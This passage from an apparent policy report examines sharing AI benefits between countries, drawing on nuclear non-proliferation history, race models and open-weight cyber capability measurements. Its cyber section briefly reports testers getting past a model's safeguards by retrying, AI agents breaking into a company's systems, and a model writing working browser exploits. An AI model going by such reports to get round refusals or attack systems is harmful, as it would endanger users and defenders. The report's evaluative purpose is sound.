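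The draft deals with defectors more thoroughly than the other proposals. A state would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Chip-making equipment could move between members only if the United States and China both agreed, because a state might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving is hard to prevent in practice. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. Their last resort is force, including cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

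### What a rival would want

Money or access may be enough to persuade a bystander state, meaning one with no realistic chance of building the most advanced AI, because it gives up little by accepting limits. Some bystanders are harder to include for other reasons. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its disputed status complicates its membership of any treaty that includes China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

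By stopping, a rival such as China would give up its chance of leading and its protection against an American lead. Suppose that stopping alone would cost China 60 but lower its own expected loss by 15, and that the United States would value the result at 40. China would need a payment of at least 45, but the United States would pay at most 40, so no payment would be acceptable to both.

If both countries stopped, neither would fall behind, and the cost to each might drop to 25. Each would gain 15 from its own restraint and 40 from the other's, so both would be 30 better off without any payment. Either could still gain 10 by cheating unnoticed, since it would save 25 and lose only 15. But if the other country found out and started again, the cheating country would lose the 40. Rivals can therefore use their own restraint as the conditional benefit, as long as each can see what the other is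 doing.

Scher and colleagues base their agreement on this kind of exchange and add substantial power sharing. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and each could veto the council's decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing any training run above 10²² calculations, an amount that sixteen powerful chips could complete in about a week. This would give each country a say over the work of the other's laboratories. Other countries might be invited to the council's debates.

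Scher and colleagues concede that this would end the United States' technological lead. They think the lead is short, because the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused. If both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, unless the agreement covered the rest of the world. They also accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to such terms.

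O'Keefe leaves open whether the Chips for Peace coalition should admit only democracies. If it excluded China, its controls on chips would probably look to Beijing like the existing American ones with more countries enforcing them. China would have even more reason to finish building its own chip industry, and if it succeeded, that would weaken the threat that holds the coalition together.

Dennis and colleagues write that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect sharing with competitors to raise greater political and security problems than sharing with other countries.

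### Whether sharing discourages theft and sabotage

A state that is losing the race can also steal the leader's model weights or disable its data centres. Supporters of sharing argue that a state has less reason to do either if it receives a good share of the benefits. They rely more on reasoning than on past cases, and their argument is more convincing for theft than for sabotage.

If a stolen model would be worth 10 to a state and monitored access to it is worth 8, stealing it gains the state only 2 more and puts that access at risk. But the owner can cut off access, so a stolen copy is useful as insurance. The controls that make sharing safer for the owner therefore preserve part of the motive to steal.

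Sabotage usually comes from fear of what the other side will do with a technology. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet cyberweapon to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. They feared an Iranian bomb, and an offer of cheap Iranian electricity would have done little to reassure them. A government that expects AI to give its rival military dominance is in a similar position.

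Some kinds of sharing address that fear. The United States gives other governments, including China, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, which makes all of them safer despite their mistrust. Scher and colleagues mention a bolder option, in which the United States and China would each install switches in their large chip clusters that let the other shut them down permanently. Neither would then need to bomb the other's clusters to stop them. But each would have to trust the other not to use the switches in an unrelated dispute, and the switches would be an obvious target for hackers.

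### What governments offered in 2025 and 2026

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days, came closest to a worldwide conditional offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, explained a week before the rule was due to take effect that it sorted every country into one of three groups. A country's group determined its access to the most powerful AI chips and whether companies could store advanced model weights there. Close American allies faced almost no restrictions and countries under arms embargoes faced the tightest. Most countries were in between. Their chip purchases were limited, but companies there could buy more if they met American security requirements.

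The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it pursued deals with individual countries instead. That July, CNAS (2025), another American think tank, advised the administration to keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in computing power. CNAS also recommended helping other countries to use AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing power. The advice aimed at American leadership, but it might also improve safety if it led fewer governments to try to build frontier systems.

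President Trump's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, also from July 2025, invited groups of companies to propose export packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications. The government would help finance the packages it chose. Each package had to include security measures for the AI systems and comply with American export controls. The order told officials to help partner countries adopt "pro-innovation" rules that would suit American systems, but it did not require buyers to regulate dangerous AI.

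China published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in the same month. It called for helping developing countries with infrastructure and training, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan also called for risk assessment and a common safety framework, but it did not make the help depend on them. O'Keefe had warned in 2024 that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese technological aid that came with fewer demands.

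These offers can attract governments that rarely cooperate. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) presents this as a success that decades of diplomacy had failed to achieve. But agreeing to work with the United States on AI is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory.

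The American offers came with duties to protect chips and model weights, which helps safety by keeping them away from people who might misuse them. These duties resemble the non-proliferation part of Chips for Peace, but the offers lacked its domestic safety rules. China's plan had no comparable conditions. On the whole, both governments used access to AI to win partners and markets.

Their rivalry also makes a conditional offer more expensive. If the state in the example could get a Chinese package worth 5 without signing anything, and would lose it by joining an American-led agreement, the United States would have to offer 11 instead of 6. If the Chinese package were worth more than 14, the United States would have to offer more than 20. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the competition has already slowed progress towards an international safety framework.

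The two governments could avoid bidding against each other by attaching the same minimum requirement to their offers, even if they agreed on nothing else. One option is a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers and report how much computing power those customers use. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce such rules without waiting for a treaty.

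## What sharing nuclear technology achieved

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for sharing technology in exchange for restraint. Since the 1950s, countries with nuclear technology have helped others use it for electricity, medicine and farming, on the understanding that the recipients would not build bombs. Several of the AI proposals borrow from this bargain. Researchers have decades of data on it but disagree about whether it limited the spread of nuclear weapons or contributed to it.

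### Atoms for Peace and the treaty that followed

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody used it for weapons. Governments supplied most of the technology to each other directly rather than through the agency, and American officials valued the influence this gave them. In a 1957 report cited by Miller (2017) in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the National Security Council expected American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology to make other countries more willing to accept inspections.

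The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned these arrangements into a general exchange. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The five members that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and to negotiate on disarmament. The benefit is in Article IV, which affirms every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchange equipment, materials and information, but sets no amounts.

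Much of the equipment used in peaceful nuclear programs can also be used to make weapons. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make highly enriched uranium, and a reprocessing plant can extract the plutonium that forms in used fuel. A country that makes or recycles its own fuel is therefore much closer to being able to build a bomb than one that buys it. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

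### Evidence that sharing spread the bomb

India is one of two case studies in *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009), which offers the broadest statistical evidence against nuclear sharing. The paper covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start and to complete a weapons programme, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying reactors. One explanation is that trained people and working laboratories make a later weapons programme cheaper, so a smaller provocation is enough to start one.

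Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied only the most dangerous kind of nuclear help, which he called "sensitive" assistance: helping another state design or build a bomb, giving it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Ordinary reactors did not count. Using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, he estimated how much this help changed a country's chance of acquiring the bomb in a given year, controlling for income, industry, rivalries and alliances.

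Sensitive help raised the risk by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338%. When Kroenig compared recipients only with very similar countries, the increase was more than 1,200%.

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Only nine countries acquired the bomb in those years, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. The published margin of error runs from about twice the risk to nearly thirty times the risk (calculated here). Kroenig removed each of the three countries in turn and still found an effect. But nine of the twelve recipients on his list had no bomb by 2000, among them Japan, Brazil and Egypt. North Korea became the fourth recipient to succeed when it tested one in 2006.

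The IAEA also runs its own sharing programme, called technical cooperation, which is the closest nuclear equivalent to an international body for distributing benefits. The agency also works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but in a 2014 study that Miller cites, Brown and Kaplow found that countries receiving its help with the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mine to used fuel, were more likely to seek them.

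### Why power stations may have been different

Miller asked whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to go on to build bombs, a narrower question than Fuhrmann's. Twenty-eight countries ran or started to build power reactors between 1945 and 2009 without ever pursuing a weapon. The table compares countries that had a power reactor in operation or under construction with those that had neither.

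| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Chance that a country seeking the bomb faced American sanctions in a given year | 29% | 8.9% |

The top row is weak evidence for the old fear, because it rests on only about fifteen decisions to start a weapons programme (calculated here from the percentages). Rich industrial countries are also more likely to have both reactors and the means to build a bomb. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, he estimated that an energy programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, but he could not distinguish this from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the same odds by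 about seven.

Miller attributes the weak link to the political effects of having reactors. Other governments watch an energy programme closely because it involves purchases from foreign firms, occupies large, visible sites and usually comes with inspections. American intelligence overestimated the weapons programmes of countries with energy programmes in 48.1% of its assessments, compared with 15.2% for other countries, so the attention made analysts more alert but not much more accurate.

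Reactors also make a country easier to punish, because a government that started building a bomb could lose the fuel for its power stations. Thirty-one countries had operating nuclear power programmes in 2017, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

These restraints sometimes failed. South Africa, India and Pakistan all used their energy programmes to justify plants that later made bomb material. France designed power reactors that could also produce plutonium for weapons, and the United States did not threaten it with sanctions.

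### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted as sharing. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. For some of them, an agreement may have reflected an interest in nuclear technology rather than caused it. Miller's definition, by contrast, is too narrow, because it leaves out research reactors, which is where India got its plutonium.

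Suppliers also didn't choose recipients at random. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann) found little sign that a wish to prevent proliferation guided civilian exports. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig) attributed sensitive help to the supplier's strategic position, with suppliers more willing to help states that shared their enemies. States with dangerous enemies have more reason to want a bomb, with or without help. Kroenig controlled for rivalries, but nobody can measure how badly a government secretly wanted a weapon. France gave Israel a weapon design as well as a reprocessing plant, so the Israeli case is little evidence of whether peaceful aid gets diverted to weapons.

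So few countries have started weapons programmes or built bombs that one doubtful case can change a result. Iran is doubtful because it began its weapons programme while work on its only power reactor had stopped. Without Iran, Miller's simplest model no longer gives even weak evidence that energy programmes encourage proliferation. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, weapons programmes produced a bomb 50% of the time in countries with an energy programme and 29% of the time in countries without one, though the difference could still be due to chance.

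The findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Help with enrichment and reprocessing probably did spread nuclear weapons, because it enabled recipients to make the material for them. Reactors that ran on imported fuel did much less to spread weapons, and the need for that fuel gave suppliers leverage over recipients. The effect of civilian cooperation in general is the hardest to judge, because it includes both kinds of help along with training and basic research.

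### Did Article IV persuade anyone to join?

Most members gave up little by renouncing the bomb because they had never planned to build one. Article IV may have made the treaty look fairer to them, but it is hard to know whether they would have stayed out without it. Countries that had both the means to build a bomb and a reason to want one provide better evidence of Article IV's effect.

Sweden began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. By the early 1960s its reactors depended on American heavy water, which some reactors need to run, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then decided that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense, and these came with inspections. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to steer countries towards such reactors.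 This all happened before the treaty existed.

Taiwan had already ratified the treaty when it was working towards a bomb. At a meeting in 1977, most officials favoured accepting American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats, and Canada also threatened to withhold power reactors unless Seoul gave up its plan for a reprocessing plant. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. The United States had also threatened to withdraw its military protection, which Miller says played a key role.

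Miller warns that these countries were all friendly to the United States and so unusually easy to pressure. Kroenig's figures suggest that an alliance with a nuclear power made a country less likely to acquire the bomb, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, credits concerted American action for the small number of nuclear states. Together, this evidence suggests that protection and the threat of cut-offs did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than the promise in Article IV. Sharing the technology still mattered because it made that threat possible.

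Access to nuclear technology was also a weak inducement to join the treaty because countries could get it without joining. Until 1978 the United States did not require buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of exporters, did not require it until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel obtained nuclear technology from abroad without ever joining the treaty. Membership did not guarantee restraint either, since Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons after joining.

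### The complaint that the promise was not kept

Many countries without nuclear weapons think they got the worse side of the bargain. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their arsenals more than fifty years after promising to negotiate on disarmament. IAEA members must help pay for inspections, while the agency's technical cooperation depends largely on voluntary contributions.

The sharpest dispute is over enrichment and reprocessing. Article IV doesn't mention either, but many governments read the right to peaceful technology as including both. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the United States has tried for decades to deny these technologies even to its closest partners. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to ban their sale to countries that didn't already have them, but the group could not agree. To a country without nuclear weapons,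 such restrictions look like rich states changing a promise after getting what they wanted in return. Suppliers see the promise as a loophole that lets a government get close to a bomb legally, as Iran did.

Both complaints have some force, because the treaty promised a right to technology without saying which technology. In 2008 the suppliers' group made matters worse by exempting India from its inspection rule, even though India had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. India thus received the same benefit as countries that had honored the treaty for decades.

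### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and compare what a plant holds with what it should hold. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. A model's weights are a file, and a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so no stocktaking would reveal the theft. AI chips are more like uranium because few firms make them and inspectors can count them, but chips are not used up, and counting them doesn't show what they have computed.

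Nuclear electricity is also easier to separate from nuclear weapons than useful AI is from dangerous AI. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs around 90%. A country can generate electricity with fuel that cannot cause a nuclear explosion, as long as someone else makes the fuel. An AI model that finds flaws in software for a defender can find them for an attacker too, so a supplier must control how people use the system as well as who has it.

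The nuclear bargain could work slowly because weapons took years to build. Israel took about eight years to assemble one after French help began. The United States noticed the construction of North Korea's reactor in 1982 but did not rally other governments until 1992, by which time North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. A ten-year delay would make an AI agreement useless if the American lead in AI is as short as Scher and colleagues think.

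Far more governments also want AI than wanted the bomb. The treaty let members keep the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and forbade a weapon that most of them could do without. A limit on the most capable general AI systems would deny almost every government something it wants for its economy, so a promise as vague as the one in Article IV would probably secure less restraint.

### What carries over

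The distinction between supplying nuclear fuel and supplying the means to make it applies well to AI. Controlled access to an AI system is like imported fuel, except that cutting it off takes effect sooner, since a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel it already has. Sharing model weights or the knowledge to train new systems is more like building the recipient an enrichment plant. Recipients of controlled access will resent depending on the supplier, as recipients did in the nuclear case. An AI agreement could at least avoid Article IV's ambiguity by stating from the start which systems it will not share.

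Sharing can also make the recipient easier to monitor. A government that runs its AI on a foreign company's servers leaves records there, much as a nuclear energy programme produces contracts and inspection reports. But a government that wanted to hide its AI work would avoid the service, just as Israel and North Korea built their bombs without a nuclear power industry.

The restraints Miller describes came mostly from policies that governments adopted because they worried that civilian reactors would lead to bombs. These policies depend on suppliers that are willing to enforce them, and a supplier with competitors has less power to do so. CNAS reports that the United States is losing its ability to advance non-proliferation through civil nuclear sales. American and Chinese offers of AI already compete in a similar way. Exporters can agree on common conditions, but agreement can be slow.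 The United States set an inspection rule on its own in 1978, and the nuclear suppliers adopted it only in 1992, two years after Pakistan assembled its first weapon.

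## How sharing can spread dangerous capabilities or speed up development

The danger of sharing AI depends on what is shared. The same was true of nuclear technology, where suppliers did far less harm by selling fuel than by helping to build enrichment plants. A malaria drug or a bank transfer is hard to turn into a weapon, but sharing a model's weights could help a terrorist group, or bring a trailing developer close enough to the leader to make both reckless.

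Dennis and colleagues worry most about sharing that lets more people use or build highly capable systems. A government could use them for intrusive surveillance, and governments or private groups might use them to develop weapons, including biological agents. The harm would cross borders and might be worst in poor countries, which have less money to respond. A larger and more varied group of users would also make common security standards harder to maintain. Dennis and colleagues think the harm could outweigh the benefits of sharing.

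### Ranking the forms of sharing

The danger depends on what a recipient could do with a benefit and on whether the giver can take it back. The table ranks forms of sharing roughly from safest to most dangerous. The ranking is this report's judgement, based partly on the options that Dennis and colleagues describe.

| What the recipient gets | Scope for misuse | Can the giver withdraw it? | Help in a race |
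|---|---|---|---|
| Finished products, such as medicines | Very small | Only future deliveries | None |
| Cash | Small, unless the recipient buys AI or weapons | Only future payments | Depends on how the recipient spends it |
| Access to older or narrow models | Small | Yes | Little |
| Controlled access to a leading model | Moderate, because the owner can monitor use | Yes | Some, because the model's answers can help train a rival |
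| Computing power | Large | Yes for cloud services, no for delivered chips | Large |
| Published weights of a leading model | Very large, because users can remove the safeguards | No | Large |
| Training methods for leading models | Very large for anyone with enough chips | No | Very large |

Sharing a medicine is safer than sharing the model that designed it, because the same model might also design poisons. Sharing cash can also speed up AI development. A payment of $1 billion would cover the compute for about a dozen training runs like GPT-4's (calculated here from its estimated cost), if the recipient could buy the chips. Most poor countries have more urgent uses for the money, but if a leading developer paid its main rival in advance, to build trust before either had won the race, the rival might spend the money on its next model.

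Training methods, chips and engineers are of little use without one another, so sharing only one of them is safer than sharing all three, but also less useful. Giving a country everything it needs for an independent AI industry would also give it most of what it needs to build a dangerous system.

### How shared technology can undo what shared money achieves

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the winner's safety is the lead divided by the enmity. If the lead is 0.4 and the enmity is 0.5, safety is 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. A deal to share profits that lowered the enmity to 0.4 would raise safety to 1. But if the deal also included computing power that halved the lead to 0.2, safety would fall to 0.5. The risk of disaster would then be 50%, compared with 20% without any sharing (calculated for this report, like the other race figures in this section).

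Sharing makes this race safer only if it cuts enmity by a larger proportion than it cuts the lead. In Bova and colleagues' model, the half-prize pledge, with a mild dislike of donating, cuts effective enmity by 44%. If the lead were also halved, the winner's safety would still fall from 0.8 to 0.72.

Shared technology can also bring in new competitors. With two firms, the average risk of disaster is 22.9% with no sharing and 13.2% under the half-prize pledge. If shared chips and training methods created a third contender, the risk would be 19.0% even if all three firms had signed the pledge. With a fourth, it would be 24.2%, slightly worse than with two firms and no sharing.

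These figures assume that the newcomers are as likely to lead as the existing firms, which is implausible for most recipients. Giving cloud credits to a network of clinics, for example, does not narrow the gap between two frontier developers. The leader's advantage shrinks when someone helps the runner-up directly or publishes something the runner-up can use.

Because chip supplies are limited, sharing them may also leave the leader with fewer. Dennis and colleagues warn that this could slow progress at the frontier, which people who worry that AI is developing too fast might welcome. The race model, however, doesn't count slower progress as a benefit. Moving a chip from the leader to the runner-up shrinks the lead more than giving the runner-up a new chip, because the leader also loses one.

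### How far published models trail the best closed ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how soon hacking abilities become available to anyone who wants them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models whose weights anyone can download with closed models that stay under their developers' control. AISI tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks.

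GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. In a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. The gap with closed models was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The network attack result is weaker evidence, because AISI tested only a few networks and none had defenders fighting back.

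Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI also found that open models had trailed by an average of four months on its index of general ability since January 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months, so it is unclear whether the gap in general ability is closing, but it has stayed well under a year.

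Closed models could still pull ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quotes Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, as saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems.

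Price and safeguards do little to hold users back. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally blocked a task, but the testers got past them by retrying a few times.

Controlled access to a year-old closed model probably gives a would-be hacker little that he couldn't get from models he can already download, and the closed model's owner can monitor how he uses it. Governments could therefore share older models widely at little extra risk of cyberattack. However, AISI tested only cyber abilities, so its results don't show whether older models would also give little extra help with biological weapons.

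### The strongest tools go to a few

Developers have responded to the danger by limiting who can use their strongest systems. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

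A restricted release to a small group cannot include every hospital, water company and tax office that hackers might attack. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to prepare, but this mainly helps defenders who can use the closed models. The rest go without the best tools until attackers have similar ones without safeguards. Restricted release may well be right for a model that can break into well-protected networks, but it is the opposite of equal access and excludes some of the weakest defenders.

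Outsiders still gain when a tester finds a flaw in popular software and the maker fixes it for everyone. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. People who install updates late remain exposed for longer. Testers may never examine software written for a single ministry.

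Open models can help defenders who don't have access to restricted ones. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a dispute over how much open models help defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that fast. Governments seem to have paid more attention to closed models so far, and the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly leave out open ones.

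### When recipients gain from speed

Sharing cash avoids most of these problems, but people whose income rises with AI profits have a reason to want more AI sooner. Dennis and colleagues say one advantage of a public fund that holds AI shares is that its investment could support AI progress. People who think development is already too fast would see this as a disadvantage.

Income from such a fund could also turn voters against safety rules. The Sanders proposal is meant to pay each American more than $1,000 a year. A rule that permanently halved the value of the fund's shares would cost each of them about $500 a year (calculated here), and voters would complain to politicians.

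Alaska's oil fund offers some indirect evidence on whether sharing an industry's profits makes people want it to grow faster. Residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982, and in a 1999 advisory vote about 83% opposed using part of the fund's earnings to help pay for public services. The vote is good evidence that people soon treat a dividend as theirs, but not that it makes them want faster drilling. Many Alaskans support more oil production, but the industry also provides jobs and has long paid for much of the state's budget, so it is hard to tell how much the dividend adds to that support.

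Alaska's dividend would be a poor guide to AI even if its effect were clear. The state's fund invests around the world, so a new oil well makes little difference to next year's payment. A fund that held only AI shares would tie its recipients' income much more closely to the AI industry.

Fear of disaster could still outweigh the money. American regulators usually value a one-in-10,000 reduction in the risk of death at more than $1,000 per person. If voters believed that a one-year pause would cut their own risk of dying in an AI disaster by that much, it would be worth losing a year's dividend (calculated here). Voters who doubted the danger would see only the lost dividend. Governments may be easier to sway with money, especially if AI payments became a large part of a poor country's budget.

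Funds could give recipients less reason to oppose safety rules by investing in the whole economy, as Alaska's does, or by paying a fixed amount. But either option would be weaker insurance against unemployment than AI shares. Those shares should be worth most when AI is most profitable, which may also be when it disrupts the most jobs.

### Sharing technology with less risk

The most direct attempt to reconcile access with safety is a framework that Adan and colleagues published at the University of Oxford in December 2025. Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also describes what developing countries need before they can benefit and specific ways to share. Redistribution is easy to combine with non-proliferation, but technology transfer is much harder because many of the chips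 and skills that help a country build useful AI would also help it build dangerous AI.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposed that governments at India's AI summit in February 2026 commit to open-weight models, shared data and responsible licences. It also suggested patent pools, which have helped poor countries get medicines. A licence does not stop a criminal who has already downloaded the weights from misusing them, but the proposal concentrates on modest, multilingual models for uses such as health and farming, which are probably safe to publish. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* suggests deciding how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks in context.

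For stronger models, controlled access is the safer choice. Cloud companies could check whether customers who rent shared computing power are training a risky model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an American-led alliance that would license its models to other organisations. Monitors would have to make sure nobody copied a model or retrained it for dangerous uses, much as nuclear inspectors check that nobody diverts fuel.

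A supplier can monitor how customers use its model, but it cannot take back what they have already learned from it. For example, a developer can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI treats this as one way open developers might keep up with the frontier. A supplier can limit how many answers each customer gets, but that also limits honest users.

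Hardware could make shared chips less risky. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips. The processor could prove what a chip had computed or enforce agreed rules on its use. A country could then own its chips while others checked that it was not training a forbidden system. Two hostile blocs that could not agree on a design could each supply their own security processor, and the chip would shut down if the two processors disagreed. Governments would also have to oversee chip factories and deal with the AI chips that lack these processors.

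Inspectors would find large-scale cheating more easily than small-scale. If they tested one chip in a thousand and a thousand chips were compromised, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If a hundred were compromised, the chance would be about 10% (calculated here). Secretly training a frontier model would take a great many chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one to extract a powerful model. These controls therefore suit shared computing power better than shared models. Dennis and colleagues say the technology needs much more research.

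Another approach is to share protective technology first. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides wanted to prevent accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

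Few areas of AI safety research can be shared without also risking the spread of capabilities or dangerous information. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made them safer but also more capable. Testing whether a model can help make biological weapons may reveal sensitive information about those weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could more suitably work together on shared protocols and on ways to check that others are keeping an agreement.

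In the race model, precautions slow a team down, so sharing methods that reduce this slowdown would be very valuable. In the earlier example, halving the lead cut the winner's safety to 0.5. If both teams then received a method that halved the speed they lose to any given precaution, the winner's safety would return to 1. A method that also made AI more capable might help the runner-up more than the leader, which would narrow the lead and undo some of this gain.

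### The danger of leaving countries out

Withholding technology also has risks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns of deep instability if countries suffer the harms of AI while missing its benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares the problem with biosafety, where failures in poorer countries threaten rich ones too.

Exclusion could also create the competitors it is meant to prevent. If a government decided to build frontier models because it could not get reliable access to anyone else's, the risk in the race model would rise just as if shared chips had created a new contender. A single training run is forecast to cost $1 billion, which is too much for most companies, but dozens of governments could afford it if they found the chips and engineers. A government that started its programme out of distrust would also be less likely to admit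 foreign inspectors.

Refusing to share a closed model may delay the spread of its cyber abilities by only about half a year, if open models keep up their recent pace. Restrictions on chips can hold a country back for longer, but they give it a reason to develop its own chips. Most governments would find it far cheaper to use another country's model than to build one, if they trusted the supplier not to switch it off. But controlled access is safe to offer mainly because the supplier can switch it off, so a government that needs AI for its hospitals or army may build its own model anyway.

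## Conditional and unconditional sharing: where justice and safety conflict

Under conditional sharing, only those who meet stated terms receive benefits. For example, a supplier that can switch off a shared AI system can insist on safety rules in return for access. But many people who want AI's gains shared believe that poorer countries are owed a share, and a debtor may not normally add new terms to a debt. An employer who owes a worker last month's wages may not withhold them until she agrees to work on Sundays. How far this principle applies to AI depends on why anyone would be owed a share, and there are at least four possible reasons.

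### Compensation for a risk nobody agreed to

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a company elsewhere builds a superintelligent AI that causes a global disaster, she will suffer it too. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Building superintelligent AI exposes everyone alive to a risk of disaster.
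2. Most of those people have not agreed to the risk.
3. Fairness requires anyone who exposes others to a risk without their agreement to compensate them for the risk itself.
4. Therefore, if the AI works safely, everyone who bore the risk should receive a share of the gains.

The payment has to be for the risk rather than the harm, because the dead cannot collect damages and no company has enough money or insurance to cover a global disaster.

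American regulators value a one-in-10,000 risk of death at more than $1,000, which implies a debt of at least $100,000 per person for a 1% risk. Paying that to 8.2 billion people would cost about $820 trillion, seven times what the world now produces in a year (calculated here). A developer that halved the risk would halve its debt, so this ground for sharing rewards safety in a way the others do not.

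The main objection is that people constantly impose risks on one another, by driving or running power stations, without paying everyone exposed. Inventors don't collect payment for all the good they do either. Bostrom and colleagues concede that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits, could produce worse incentives than doing neither. The girl might gain more from AI-designed medicines than she loses by bearing the risk, and a developer could then argue that it owes her nothing.

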